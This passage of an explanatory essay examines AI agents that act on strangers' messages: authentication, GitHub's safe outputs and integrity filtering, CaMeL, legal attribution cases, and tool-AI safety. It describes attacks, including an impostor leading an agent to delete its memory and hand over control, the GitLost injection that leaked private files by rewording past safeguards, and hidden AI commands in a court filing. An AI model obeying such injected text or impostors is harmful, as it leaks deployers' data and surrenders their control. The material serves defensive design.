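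- DMARC checks that the domain in the "From" line matches one that passed SPF or DKIM. It also lets the domain's owner ask receivers to reject or set aside mail that fails.

All three checks verify a domain. If an email from a Gmail address passes, the shop knows that it came through Google's systems, but an enormous number of people share that domain. The shop relies on Google to prevent its users from writing under each other's addresses, which Google normally does. The checks also don't show who was using the account, so an email from an employee's stolen account passes just as one from the employee would.

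A fraudster can also register a domain that looks like the one the shop's supplier uses, set up all three checks correctly, and pass them. The email did come from that domain, but the supplier has no connection to it.

Authentication still helps, since without it anyone could pose as the owner by typing the owner's address into the "From" line. But it only establishes where a message came from. A correctly identified customer can still lie about a teapot, and the shop has to keep its own record of what each address may ask for.

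### A copied name in a new channel

Chat services give each account a permanent identifier, which should make senders easier to recognize. In the eighth case in *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues tested whether an agent would use this identifier. A researcher with no authority over the agent Ash repeatedly asked it for sensitive information about other people. Ash refused and referred the researcher to its deployer, Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the user ID hadn't changed and refused again.

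The researcher next opened a new private channel with Ash, still under the name "Chris". Ash had no access there to the earlier conversation or its own suspicions, and it accepted the researcher as its deployer because of the name and a confident tone. It agreed to shut down its system. It also deleted the files that held its memory, its tool settings and the description of its character, and let the researcher rename it and reassign administrative access. Because Ash could rewrite its own instructions, one mistake about identity gave a stranger lasting control.

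Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the deployer's user ID, as well as their name, in the agent's instructions. They call this a partial fix, since a Discord ID doesn't help when the same person writes by email. This approach also relies on the model to compare the sender's ID with the deployer's. Ordinary code could do that before the model saw the message, so the message's tone couldn't affect the result.

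OpenClaw, the software Ash ran on, has this kind of control. By default, when an unknown account sends the agent a direct message, the software replies with a pairing code and doesn't pass the message to the model. The deployer has to approve the code before the agent will talk to that account. A deployer can instead write an allowlist of accounts, open the agent to everyone, or turn direct messages off. Separate settings control which groups the agent takes part in and whether someone has to mention it by name to get a reply.

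Pairing controls who can talk to the agent, but not what they can ask for. If the deployer approves someone to arrange a lunch, that person could later ask for files, and the model would have to judge that request by itself. Pairing suits a personal assistant that a few people use, but at the shop, the teapot customer would have received a code at 2 a.m. and had to wait for the owner to wake up and approve it.

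### Agents that can only ask

GitHub's own product for repository agents, GitHub Agentic Workflows, separates these questions more carefully. GitHub (2026) released it in public preview on June 11. Maintainers describe an agent's job in ordinary language, and the software turns the description into a standard GitHub workflow.

GitHub's *Under the hood* says the designers assumed the agent would try to read and change things it shouldn't. The agent therefore runs in an isolated container without passwords or keys. A separate program holds the key for the agent's language model and forwards the agent's requests to the model. A firewall limits which websites the agent can contact.

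The agent can read the repository but not change it. To post a comment or propose a code change, it submits a request, which GitHub calls a "safe output". After the agent finishes, ordinary code checks that the maintainers allowed this kind of action and that the number of requests is within the limit. It also removes secrets and unwanted links from the text. A separate job with the necessary permission then carries out the remaining requests. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, the default limits for a run include one comment and one pull request.

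Suppose a stranger's issue persuades such an agent to label every issue in the project as spam. The agent can submit the requests, but the software discards them if the maintainers allowed only comments. The stranger still controls when the agent runs and much of the run's content, but the agent can only comment.

The name "safe outputs" slightly overstates the protection. The checks cover the kind and number of actions and some features of the text, but not whether a comment is true or helpful. Safety also depends on which outputs the maintainers allow. They can choose ones that publish content or, in an experimental option, merge a pull request once it has met the project's conditions.

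### Five levels of trust

Safe outputs limit what the agent can do, and integrity filtering limits what it can read. GitHub gives each issue, comment and pull request an integrity level, which indicates how far an agent should trust it. The level depends on who wrote the item and who has endorsed it. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, describes five levels.

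| Level | What normally gets it |
|---|---|
| `merged` | Merged pull requests, and code in the project's main branch |
| `approved` | Anything written by the project's owners, members and invited collaborators, and everything in a private repository |
| `unapproved` | Contributions from people who have contributed before or are contributing for the first time |
| `none` | Anything from people with no history in the project |
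| `blocked` | Anything from users the maintainers have blocked |

Maintainers set a minimum level for each workflow, which might be `merged` for an agent that reviews code and `approved` for one that updates the documentation. When the agent requests a list of issues from GitHub, the software removes any below that level before the model sees the list, and records what it removed. GitHub applies a minimum of `approved` in public repositories unless the maintainers choose another, and applies no automatic minimum in private ones.

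The levels replaced an older on-off setting called "lockdown" in a release on March 19. GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) said they control "what content can trigger your workflows", but according to the product's documentation, they filter what the agent reads during a run. A stranger's issue may therefore start an agent that can't read the issue.

Maintainers can change the level of particular items, for example to let an agent read a stranger's useful bug report. GitHub Next's account gives the order in which the software applies these changes:

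1. The author's relationship to the project sets the starting level.
2. If the author is on a list of trusted users or bots, the level rises to `approved`.
3. An approval label on the item also raises it to `approved`.
4. So does an approving reaction from a maintainer, such as a thumbs-up.
5. A disapproving reaction from a maintainer lowers the level, normally to `none`, whatever the earlier steps did.
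6. If the author is blocked, the agent never sees the item.

Suppose a contractor who has contributed to the shop's website code opens an issue, which starts at `unapproved`. The contractor is on the trusted list, so the issue rises to `approved`. A maintainer thinks the proposal is a bad idea and gives the issue a thumbs-down, which lowers it to `none`. Another maintainer's thumbs-up won't raise it again, because disapproval overrides approval.

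GitHub's reference documentation arranges the rules differently. In its version, the system checks the block list first and stops at the first rule that applies. This version also includes refusal labels, which lower an item to `none` even if it has a trusted author or an approval label, but leaves reactions out of the list because they are an optional feature. The two versions agree on blocked users, trusted users and approval labels. Neither specifies what happens to an issue with both a refusal label and a thumbs-up, so a cautious maintainer shouldn't combine them.

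### Reading and writing by tag

Integrity filtering is a simplified form of decentralized information flow control, an established method for tracking where data came from and where it may go. Every agent and item of data has secrecy tags, which record the private sources the data came from, and integrity tags, which record how trustworthy it is.

Two rules then determine what an agent may do:

- It may **read** an item if the item's secrecy tags are all among the agent's own, and the item has every integrity tag in the agent's minimum.
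- It may **write** to a place if the place has all of the agent's secrecy tags, and the place's integrity tags are all among the agent's own.

The reading rule stops an agent from reading private data it isn't cleared for or text that isn't trustworthy enough. The writing rule stops an agent that can read secrets from putting them somewhere public, and stops one that has read doubtful material from changing anything people trust more than that material.

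Suppose the shop keeps its website code in a public repository and its order records in a private one. A website agent and an orders agent each have `approved` as their only integrity tag. The website agent has no secrecy tags, and the orders agent has the secrecy tag `orders`.

| Item | Secrecy tags | Integrity tags | Website agent | Orders agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's public issue | None | None | Write only | Neither |
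| The owner's public issue | None | `approved` | Read and write | Read only |
| Merged website code | None | `approved`, `merged` | Read only | Read only |
| Order records | `orders` | `approved` | Write only | Read and write |

The orders agent can't comment on any public issue, because it may have read private orders. The website agent can add to the order records but can't read them, and it can comment on a stranger's issue that it can't read. Neither of these permissions leaks a secret or lets untrusted text in, though both look odd. In practice, the website agent's login would probably prevent it from adding to the order records.

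The component that enforces the rules only compares sets of tags, regardless of what the tags mean. Separate code written for GitHub assigns them. To connect another service, such as a company's chat system, developers would write new code to tag its data but could leave the enforcement component unchanged.

GitHub has implemented only part of this model. When GitHub Next described the system, it enforced integrity but only tracked secrecy, so it could have recorded that an agent had read private data and still let the agent post publicly.

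### GitLost

That gap matters because of an attack that Levi, of the security company Noma, described in *GitLost* on July 6, 2026. Noma's researchers opened an issue in a public repository and made it look like a routine request from a sales executive. An automatic process assigned the issue to someone, which started an agent. The issue led the agent to look up a file in one of the organization's private repositories and post its contents in a public comment. GitHub had safeguards against this, but the researchers got past them by varying the wording.

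The agent was a confused deputy because it had the organization's permission to read private repositories and the stranger prompted it to read one. According to GitHub, agents in this product can by default read only their own repository and public ones, so a maintainer must have given this agent extra credentials.

A run started by a stranger's public issue would not have had those credentials under the rule at the start of this section. The stranger wasn't entitled to ask about private files, and an agent rarely needs them to answer a public issue. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* reports that Noma likewise advises organizations to give agents only the permissions they need and to restrict what agents can post publicly.

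Safe outputs did not stop the attack, because the workflow allowed the agent to post one comment. Integrity filtering might have stopped it, since an outsider's issue would normally rank below `approved`. It is unclear whether the filter was on, so the attack is better evidence against broad read access than against the filter. In the tag model, the writing rule would have blocked the public comment even if the stranger had completely fooled the agent.

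The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported at the time that there was no fix in the code and that GitHub had not added the warning Noma proposed for the documentation. That may have changed soon afterward. GitHub's *feat* (2026), a code change from July 12, lets maintainers turn off protections against moving private data to public places, and refers to those protections as already defined. It is unclear whether GitLost prompted the protections, but they are what the writing rule requires.

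### Two out of three

Some designs depend less on who sent a message than on what an agent can do after reading it. Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, describes an earlier attack that also used a public issue to reach private repositories. He uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send data out.

Meta turned a similar idea into a design rule, the *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

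- it processes untrustworthy input
- it can reach sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate with the outside

An agent that needs all three properties should work only under supervision, such as a person approving its actions. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's and includes paying out money. That matters at the shop, where a fraudster may want a refund rather than secrets.

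The shop's agent has all three properties, because it reads strangers' emails, looks up orders and sends refunds. The owner would have to approve each refund or remove one of the properties. The GitLost agent also had all three. An agent that reads and comments on strangers' issues, but can access only a public repository, has two.

The Rule of Two is easier to apply than the permission rule because nobody has to verify the sender, but it is cruder because it treats a confirmed customer who wants 32 dollars much like an anonymous stranger who wants the whole customer list. An agent with only two of the properties can still cause trouble. *Under the hood* gives the example of an agent that has no secrets but floods a project with pointless issues.

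### Planning before reading

Another approach lets the agent use strangers' text without that text determining which tools the agent calls. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduces one such system, CaMeL. One model receives only the trusted request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts the information the program needs. The software that runs the program records where each value came from and checks this against a policy before every tool call.

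At the shop, the first model would write a program based on the owner's refund policy, without seeing the email. The program might look up the order number, check whether the customer reports a breakage, and refund the price in the order record. The second model would read the email and supply the order number and a yes or no on the breakage. A hidden instruction to send out the customer list would have no effect, because the program contains no such step. If the email asked for 45 dollars for a 32-dollar teapot, a policy could require the refund amount to come from the order record. A customer who falsely claimed the teapot was broken would still get the refund.

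On the AgentDojo benchmark, CaMeL completed 77 percent of tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84 percent for a system without the defense. That loss seems modest for protection that doesn't depend on the model spotting an attack. But AgentDojo's tasks come from a user who knows what they want. An agent whose only instruction is to do what the message asks can't write its program without reading the message. CaMeL therefore suits a shop with a definite refund policy much better than one without.

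*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that uses secrecy and integrity tags like those in the table above. GitHub Next names it as a similar approach to its own. FIDES can keep untrusted text from the main model by storing it in a variable. The main model can pass the text along or have a separate model answer a narrow question about it. If the main model reads the text directly, FIDES marks the run as less trusted, and a policy can block sensitive actions from then on. Such a policy also blocks legitimate tasks in which a stranger's words should determine a sensitive action, because it can't distinguish them from attacks.

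### When a trusted account is the problem

Permissions based on the sender give attackers a reason to become a trusted sender. In the ClawSafety tests, agents rejected unknown addresses but often obeyed emails that seemed to come from colleagues. An attacker who takes over a colleague's real account doesn't need to fake the sender.

GitHub Next concedes that its filter can't detect a stolen account. If someone steals a maintainer's account and leaves malicious comments throughout a repository, the software will label all of them `approved`. The maintainers can then block the account, but some workflows run setup steps before the agent starts, and the filter on those steps applies the minimum level without the block list. Until the maintainers also remove the stolen account from the project, a setup step could still collect its comments.

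This is a good argument against relying on identity alone, but not against matching permissions to senders. A thief who takes over an employee's email account gets that employee's permissions, which at the shop wouldn't include changing the agent's instructions. If permissions didn't depend on the sender, the thief wouldn't need the account. Losing the owner's account would be more dangerous, so the shop should confirm the owner's riskiest requests through another channel, which the agents Doug and Mira failed to do.

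A trusted sender can also innocently pass on a stranger's words. If an employee forwards the teapot email to the agent with the note "please deal with this", and the software checks only the latest sender, the agent handles the customer's text with the employee's permissions. The same problem arises with bots on GitHub. Dependabot, an automated account that proposes updates to the outside code a project uses, often quotes that code's release notes in its pull requests. Because Dependabot is on GitHub's list of trusted bots, its pull requests count as `approved`, including the parts that strangers wrote.

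Giving the run the permissions of the least trusted author would be safer, but the employee's note would then have no effect, even though the employee may have read the complaint and wanted the agent to pay. The shop needs a way for the employee to approve a particular action. If the employee writes "refund the teapot in this order", software can take the action from that instruction and use the customer's email only as background.

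### Agents that have to listen to strangers

The most serious practical objection is that an agent that ignores strangers can't do support or triage. With GitHub's automatic minimum of `approved`, for example, a triage agent can read issues only from people who already belong to the project. For community triage, GitHub recommends `unapproved`, which also lets in contributors. But many people who report bugs have used the software without ever contributing to it, so their reports rank as `none` and the agent doesn't see them.

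The maintainers could lower the minimum to `none`. GitHub suggests this for jobs such as detecting spam, as long as someone reviews the agent's output before applying it. That is a sensible tradeoff, because an agent that reads everyone's messages should have less power to act on them.

GitHub's *IssueOps* gives an example of a triage agent that any new issue can start. The agent may read the code and request at most two comments. A stranger who tricks it can make it post a silly comment, which a maintainer can delete. The study of 881 workflows also recommends limiting such agents to a fixed set of labels.

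A project that wants its agents to do more than sort reports can use two of them. The first reads every report and can only sort them. A maintainer looks through the sorted list and endorses the reports worth pursuing. The second agent, which can propose code changes, reads only the endorsed reports. The maintainer's time becomes the bottleneck, but the maintainer doesn't have to read every report.

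The objection therefore applies to a rule that ignores strangers, not to one that gives them small permissions. At the shop, an unknown sender can get a question answered at any hour and receive a link to confirm an order. The shop gives up immediate refunds to people it can't identify, but a fraudster would want those too.

### Does endorsing a message start the run?

When a maintainer endorses a stranger's issue and an agent then works on it, the maintainer may have become the initiator, depending on what the endorsement does.

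In July 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that it would automatically hold public-repository workflow runs that it identifies as potentially malicious. A held run can't start until a collaborator with write access approves it through a logged-in web session. The run exists because of an outsider, but it happens when it does because the collaborator approved it. The collaborator is therefore the run's initiator, like the developer who tags an issue for a bug-fixing agent.

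An approval label usually lets an agent read a message without starting the agent. Suppose a maintainer labels a stranger's issue in the afternoon, and a scheduled agent reads it at midnight. The agent would have run at midnight anyway, so the schedule determined the timing, and the maintainer is responsible for letting the content in. If the workflow instead starts whenever someone applies that label, the maintainer both lets the content in and is the initiator of the run.

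A maintainer can endorse a message without knowing it. If a project has turned on endorsement by reaction, a thumbs-up or a heart counts by default, so a maintainer who clicks one to thank somebody for a bug report also lets agents read a report they would otherwise have skipped. Choosing a reaction that people rarely use, such as the rocket, would make accidental endorsements less likely.

Approval labels have a different weakness. GitHub Next describes a maintainer applying them, but the documented rule checks only whether the item has the label, not who applied it. Someone with only the triage role, like the collaborator in CodeAnt's test, could apply one. A project that uses approval labels should therefore assume that anyone who can apply labels can approve a stranger's text.

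An endorsement also covers only what the maintainer saw. Code in the main branch has a fixed history, but the author of an issue can edit it after a maintainer has labeled it, and GitHub's description of the filter includes no rule for removing the label after an edit. If a stranger later adds a paragraph to an approved issue, the agent may treat the new paragraph as `approved` too. To limit the agent to the text the maintainer approved, the software would have to store that version.

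## How the law assigns actions that outsiders set off

Even an agent with carefully limited permissions will sometimes pay the wrong person or tell a customer something untrue, and somebody then has to bear the loss. The law usually holds the party that runs the system responsible for what the system does, even when an outsider set it off and nobody reviewed the result. Knowing that the customer chose the timing and that the payment was made through the owner's login isn't enough to decide who bears the loss.

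### The owner's act or the machine's

The main American text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to a message without a person reviewing it, which fits the shop's software well.

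Under section 9, an electronic record, such as an emailed order, is attributable to a person if it was "the act of the person". The official comments explain that a person's acts include those of their electronic agent. In one of their examples, a computer is programmed to order goods when it receives certain stock figures, and the order is the act of the computer's owner even though incoming data set it off. The drafters admit that this may seem obvious, but they wanted to make sure nobody could attribute the order to the machine.

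Under Section 14 of Michigan's version, the Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (2000), two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The drafters reasoned that even when nobody had the deal in mind, the necessary intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine". So if the shop's agent accepts an order for six teapots at 2 a.m., the owner can't get out of the sale on the grounds that they were asleep.

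The Act gives more protection to the person who writes in. Section 14 covers customers who freely do something that they know, or have reason to know, will lead the agent to complete a deal. A customer who asks whether a teapot is in stock, and receives one with a bill, doesn't fit that description. Under section 10, someone who orders ten teapots when they meant one can cancel if the agent gave them no chance to correct the error. They must report the error promptly, return the teapots and not have benefited from them. When the agent makes the error, the owner must normally rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

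The Act applies only to transactions between people who have agreed, at least by their conduct, to deal electronically. It probably covers a refund by email. It is much less likely to cover a repository agent that posts private files in a public comment, so the victim of such a leak would have to rely on another area of law, such as negligence.

### When the result surprises everyone

In July 2024, UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that works on international trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template that countries can enact. It expressly covers systems that don't always give the same output for the same input, which is often true of language models. UNCITRAL (2025) published it with an official guide.

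Under Article 7, any attribution procedure the parties have agreed on applies first. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) provides terms for businesses that contract through automated systems, but a stranger who emails the shop has not agreed to any such terms. Without an agreed procedure, an action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". To identify that person, a court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The person need not have known about the particular operation, and a surprising outcome does not by itself prevent attribution.

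UNCITRAL starts from the principle that a business bears the risk of what its automated system produces. Countries can soften this by adopting the optional article 8, which prevents the other party from relying on an action the business couldn't reasonably have expected if that party knew, or should have known, that the business didn't expect it. The guide mentions interference by third parties as one possible cause of such actions.

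Suppose a prankster hides text in an email that leads the shop's agent to offer the prankster 500 teapots at a cent each. The offer is still the shop's under article 7, but the prankster probably can't enforce the price, because the prankster knows the owner didn't expect it. An honest customer who received the same offer probably couldn't enforce it either, because a price of one cent is an obvious mistake. If the agent had offered 20 percent off instead, the shop would probably have to honor it, because the customer could reasonably have taken it for a sale.

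Article 8 may protect owners less than this suggests. The prankster could argue that the owner should have expected prompt injection because it is so well known. The owner could reply that the test concerns the particular action, and that general warnings about attacks don't make a one-cent offer foreseeable. If that failed, the owner would have to rely on other law, such as the rules on mistake or fraud.

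### The airline that blamed its chatbot

A system can also cause a loss by giving someone false information. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers who had already traveled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied within a week, but didn't get the reduction.

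In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued, without explaining why, that it wasn't liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

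Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy on the other page. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of 650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Rivers didn't find that anyone at the airline had meant to promise Moffatt a refund. The airline was liable even though Moffatt had started the exchange and chosen its subject.

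Small-claims decisions carry little weight as precedent, and Air Canada provided no information about how its chatbot worked. The reasoning also depends on Moffatt's honesty, because someone who tricked the chatbot into promising a free flight would struggle to show that they had reasonably relied on the promise.

### Why a court looked to the programmer

The result of some disputes depends on what a party knew, which is a difficult question when software made the deal. The leading example is *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a Singapore Court of Appeal case about a cryptocurrency exchange.

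Quoine ran the exchange and also placed most of the standing offers on it, using a program that took prices from other exchanges. In April 2017, it changed some passwords but forgot to update this program, which lost access to those prices, leaving few offers on the exchange. Two customers had borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency, from Quoine. With so few offers left, the exchange's software calculated that they might not be able to repay, and automatically placed orders on their behalf to buy ether at the best available price.

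That price came from B2C2, another trading company. When its software had too few offers to calculate a price from, it used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, roughly 250 times the market rate of about 0.04 bitcoin. In thirteen trades, B2C2 received more than 3,000 bitcoin for about 309 ether. The next day Quoine canceled the trades, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake about the price and that B2C2 knew it, which can be grounds for undoing a contract. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until they were over. If the law counted only the knowledge of people who took part in the deal, a company could avoid this rule by trading through software. Quoine instead asked the court to imagine the parties meeting on a trading floor just before the deal. The majority rejected this as artificial, because the parties had chosen to trade without such a meeting.

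The court therefore looked to the person who had programmed B2C2's software, its director Maxime Boonen. The software was deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, so its offers reflected decisions Boonen had already made. The court asked whether he had set the fallback price knowing, or having reason to know, that only someone making a mistake would accept it, and meaning to take advantage of that. Anything he learned between writing the program and the trades would count too. The court accepted that he had mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, so the contracts stood. The result didn't depend only on Boonen's knowledge, because the majority also thought the buyers had been mistaken about how reliably the exchange would work, not about the terms.

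Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, thought the court should ask what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Boonen had shown what he thought the next morning, in an email with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that people who use them shouldn't have to accept the results of an obvious malfunction.

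The majority's approach is hard to apply to the shop's agent. Nobody programmed it to refund 32 dollars when it read about a cracked teapot, and the engineers who trained the model have never heard of the shop. The nearest equivalent to Boonen is the owner, who wrote the instructions. A court could at least ask what the owner knew while the agent was running. An owner who discovers that the agent is overcharging confused customers and leaves it on should be in a worse legal position than one who never found out.

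The court also drew on an older English case about a ticket machine. The proprietor makes an offer by setting up the machine to take money, and a customer accepts by putting money in. So the customer determines when the contract is formed, as with the vending machine discussed earlier, but the proprietor has already set the terms.

### When the sender has to answer for it

A deployer who has lost money may want to recover it from the sender. If, to get 32 dollars, a customer claims that an undamaged teapot is broken, we would ordinarily call that fraud. But fraud traditionally involves deceiving a person, and here only the agent read the lie. Under England's Fraud Act 2006, a false representation counts even if it is made to a system that responds without human involvement.

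A hidden instruction to send out the customer list is harder to treat as fraud, because an instruction is neither true nor false. The deployer might instead claim that the sender gained unauthorized access to a computer. In the United States, the main law against this is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

OpenEvidence, which runs an AI service for doctors, made this argument against its competitor Pathway Medical in February 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025), it alleged that Pathway had impersonated a medical provider to get past restrictions on the service, then used dozens of prompt injections to make the service reveal how it worked. OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) also included claims for computer fraud and breach of contract. Pathway replied that the computer fraud law doesn't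 cover public websites. In *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection*, OpenEvidence's lawyer Stephen Broome argues that the legal principles aren't new, though the technical facts may be.

Courts have had little chance to decide who is right. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence dropped the case in October 2025, after Doximity, which it was also suing, bought Pathway. OpenEvidence then settled with a third company, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) describes the Doximity case as the only one left. Even a win for OpenEvidence might not help the shop much, because OpenEvidence's complaint against Pathway relied partly on the use of a false identity to get past a restriction, while anyone may write to the shop's mailbox.

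A 2026 case under the same law concerned an agent that Perplexity, an AI company, offers for shopping on Amazon. In March, a district judge barred the agent from customers' Amazon accounts after Amazon complained that the agent didn't identify itself as an AI, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). An appeals court lifted the ban in August. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court reasoned that when a user gives the agent a task on Amazon, the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers.

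Amazon's case against Perplexity is a weak analogy for a shop owner who argues that someone who hides instructions in an email has given the shop's agent a task, and has therefore accessed the shop's computers. Perplexity offered its agent to users so that they could direct it, while the attacker is misdirecting an agent that belongs to someone else. The court was also deciding only whether Amazon was likely to win.

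Judges can punish hidden instructions more directly when they target the court. SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026) describes a plaintiff who put commands in tiny white type in a court document, telling any AI that read it to side with him. The judge called this "serious litigation abuse" and barred him from filing electronically. The sanction is believed to be the first of its kind in the US, but it depends on a court's power over the people who appear before it, which a shop owner doesn't have.

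A sender who merely asks is in a much stronger legal position. Suppose a stranger openly requests another customer's address and the agent sends it. The stranger did not lie and wrote to a mailbox meant for requests, and the owner could have set up the agent to refuse. The stranger's position is weaker if the request includes a lie, such as a made-up story about mailing the customer a present. The sender's knowledge can also matter. If someone notices that the agent refunds any amount a customer names and asks for 45 dollars back on a 32-dollar teapot, they are knowingly exploiting a mistake, which is what Quoine accused B2C2 of doing.

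### Responsibility without authorship

Section 9's phrase "the act of the person" doesn't establish that the owner, rather than the customer, originated the refund. UNCITRAL explains that article 7 links an output to a person "to the exclusion of the system itself", which settles only whether the action belongs to the owner or the machine.

UNCITRAL also separates attribution from liability and from anyone's state of mind. Its drafters considered a rule for inferring a person's intention from how they had designed and used a system, but left the matter to judges. Some reasons for holding deployers responsible are practical. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act's drafters wanted to encourage businesses to add safeguards such as confirmation screens, and that reason applies whether or not the business meant to make a particular sale.

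Someone could reply that the law holds the owner responsible because the owner really is the author of the act. People often act through others. Under section 9, an order that an authorized employee types is the employer's act, and so is one that the employer's computer issues. Few people would say that the company placed the employee's order only as a legal fiction. The Singapore court, too, looked for the person whose decisions had shaped the trade. On this view, the customer's email only triggered the owner's standing decision, just as stock figures prompt a computer to reorder.

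This delegation view explains *Quoine* well, because Boonen chose the price and the software applied it exactly. It also works for the teapot case if the owner wrote a definite refund rule, but it is harder to apply to vague instructions. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* quotes the legal scholar L. H. Scholz, who argues that such instructions don't show enough intent to support a contractual promise. If so, an owner who wrote only "answer customers" isn't the author of a particular promise the agent makes, but article 7 would still attribute it to the owner.

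*Moffatt* is the hardest case for the delegation view, because the chatbot contradicted the airline's written policy and Air Canada still had to pay. A defender could argue that Air Canada was the author of the chatbot's answers because it had chosen to answer customers that way. But that general choice doesn't show that the airline meant to tell Moffatt about a 90-day period that didn't exist. A ruling that a deployer is responsible for an action therefore isn't by itself evidence that the deployer intended it.

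## Whether an agent that answers strangers is still its deployer's tool

A court can hold the shop's owner responsible for a refund without deciding whether the agent was the owner's tool when it paid. The question matters for AI safety because some people who study AI risk argue that systems that work only as tools are much safer than systems that act. A tool in this sense does nothing until a person asks, and the same person then sees the result and decides what to do with it.

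Holden Karnofsky gave the best-known version of this argument in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He was then co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and was explaining why he didn't recommend the institute, a group that worked on the dangers of very powerful AI. According to Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, he first raised the idea in 2011.

Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. He describes both tools and agents as programs that first calculate which action would best achieve some aim, given a fixed set of data. A tool then explains the answer to the user, while an agent carries it out. He thought programmers could nearly always choose the tool version, even for an AI far more capable than people. Such a system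 would sometimes be wrong, but it would have no motive to trick anyone.

Many readers doubted that people would settle for AIs that only explain. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a systems administrator described writing programs that answer a question, then letting them act with as little human input as possible once their answers are reliable. Another commenter pointed out that someone who follows a plan too complicated to understand isn't really checking it. *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, a later retrospective, also lists the commercial objection that AIs that only advise people will be less efficient and less valuable than ones that act.

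### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a more ambitious kind of tool called Scientist AI. They divide agency into intelligence, affordances (the ways a system can act on the world) and goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes to others), and argue that an AI needs all three to escape human control. A Scientist AI would be very intelligent but have no goals, and could only answer questions with probabilities. It would keep no memory from one question to the next.

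Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could turn a non-agentic AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do, carrying out its answers and telling it what happened next. An email trigger and a refund tool automate much of this, because each email gives the model something new to respond to and the tool carries out the response.

Yoshua Bengio launched the organization LawZero in June 2025, with $40 million from philanthropists, to build a Scientist AI, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the current design. A model called the Predictor estimates probabilities, and its developers never reward it for the consequences of its answers. Separate code, which people can inspect, takes any actions.

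That code uses the Predictor as a guardrail. It compares the predicted probability of some harm if an output goes out (p₁) with the probability if it doesn't (p₀), and withholds the output when

log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − log(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) ≥ α

where the developers choose both the harm and the threshold α. With a threshold of 1, the code would withhold anything that multiplies the odds of harm by about 2.7 or more. Suppose a stranger asks the shop's agent for another customer's address, and sending it would raise the chance that somebody harasses her from 0.1 to 10 percent. The odds would rise about 111-fold, so the guardrail would block the email, no matter who had asked.

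The design would also record the teapot email as the fact that someone wrote that a teapot had arrived cracked, not as an order to pay. Bengio and colleagues expect treating text this way to help against prompt injection, but their safety argument covers neither prompt injection nor agents built on top of the Predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining the Predictor with independent checks and operational controls. A guardrail against harm can make an agent safer, but it would still let the student have the homework essay, so it doesn't ensure that the agent works only for its deployer.

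### Who asks and who decides

The same driver asks Google Maps for a route, reads it and decides whether to take it. The shop's agent also acts only when somebody asks, but the person asking is a customer, who sees only the reply. The agent makes the payment itself, and the owner may never review what it did. So it is not very reassuring that the agents in *Agents of Chaos* rarely acted on their own initiative, because strangers could still prompt them to act.

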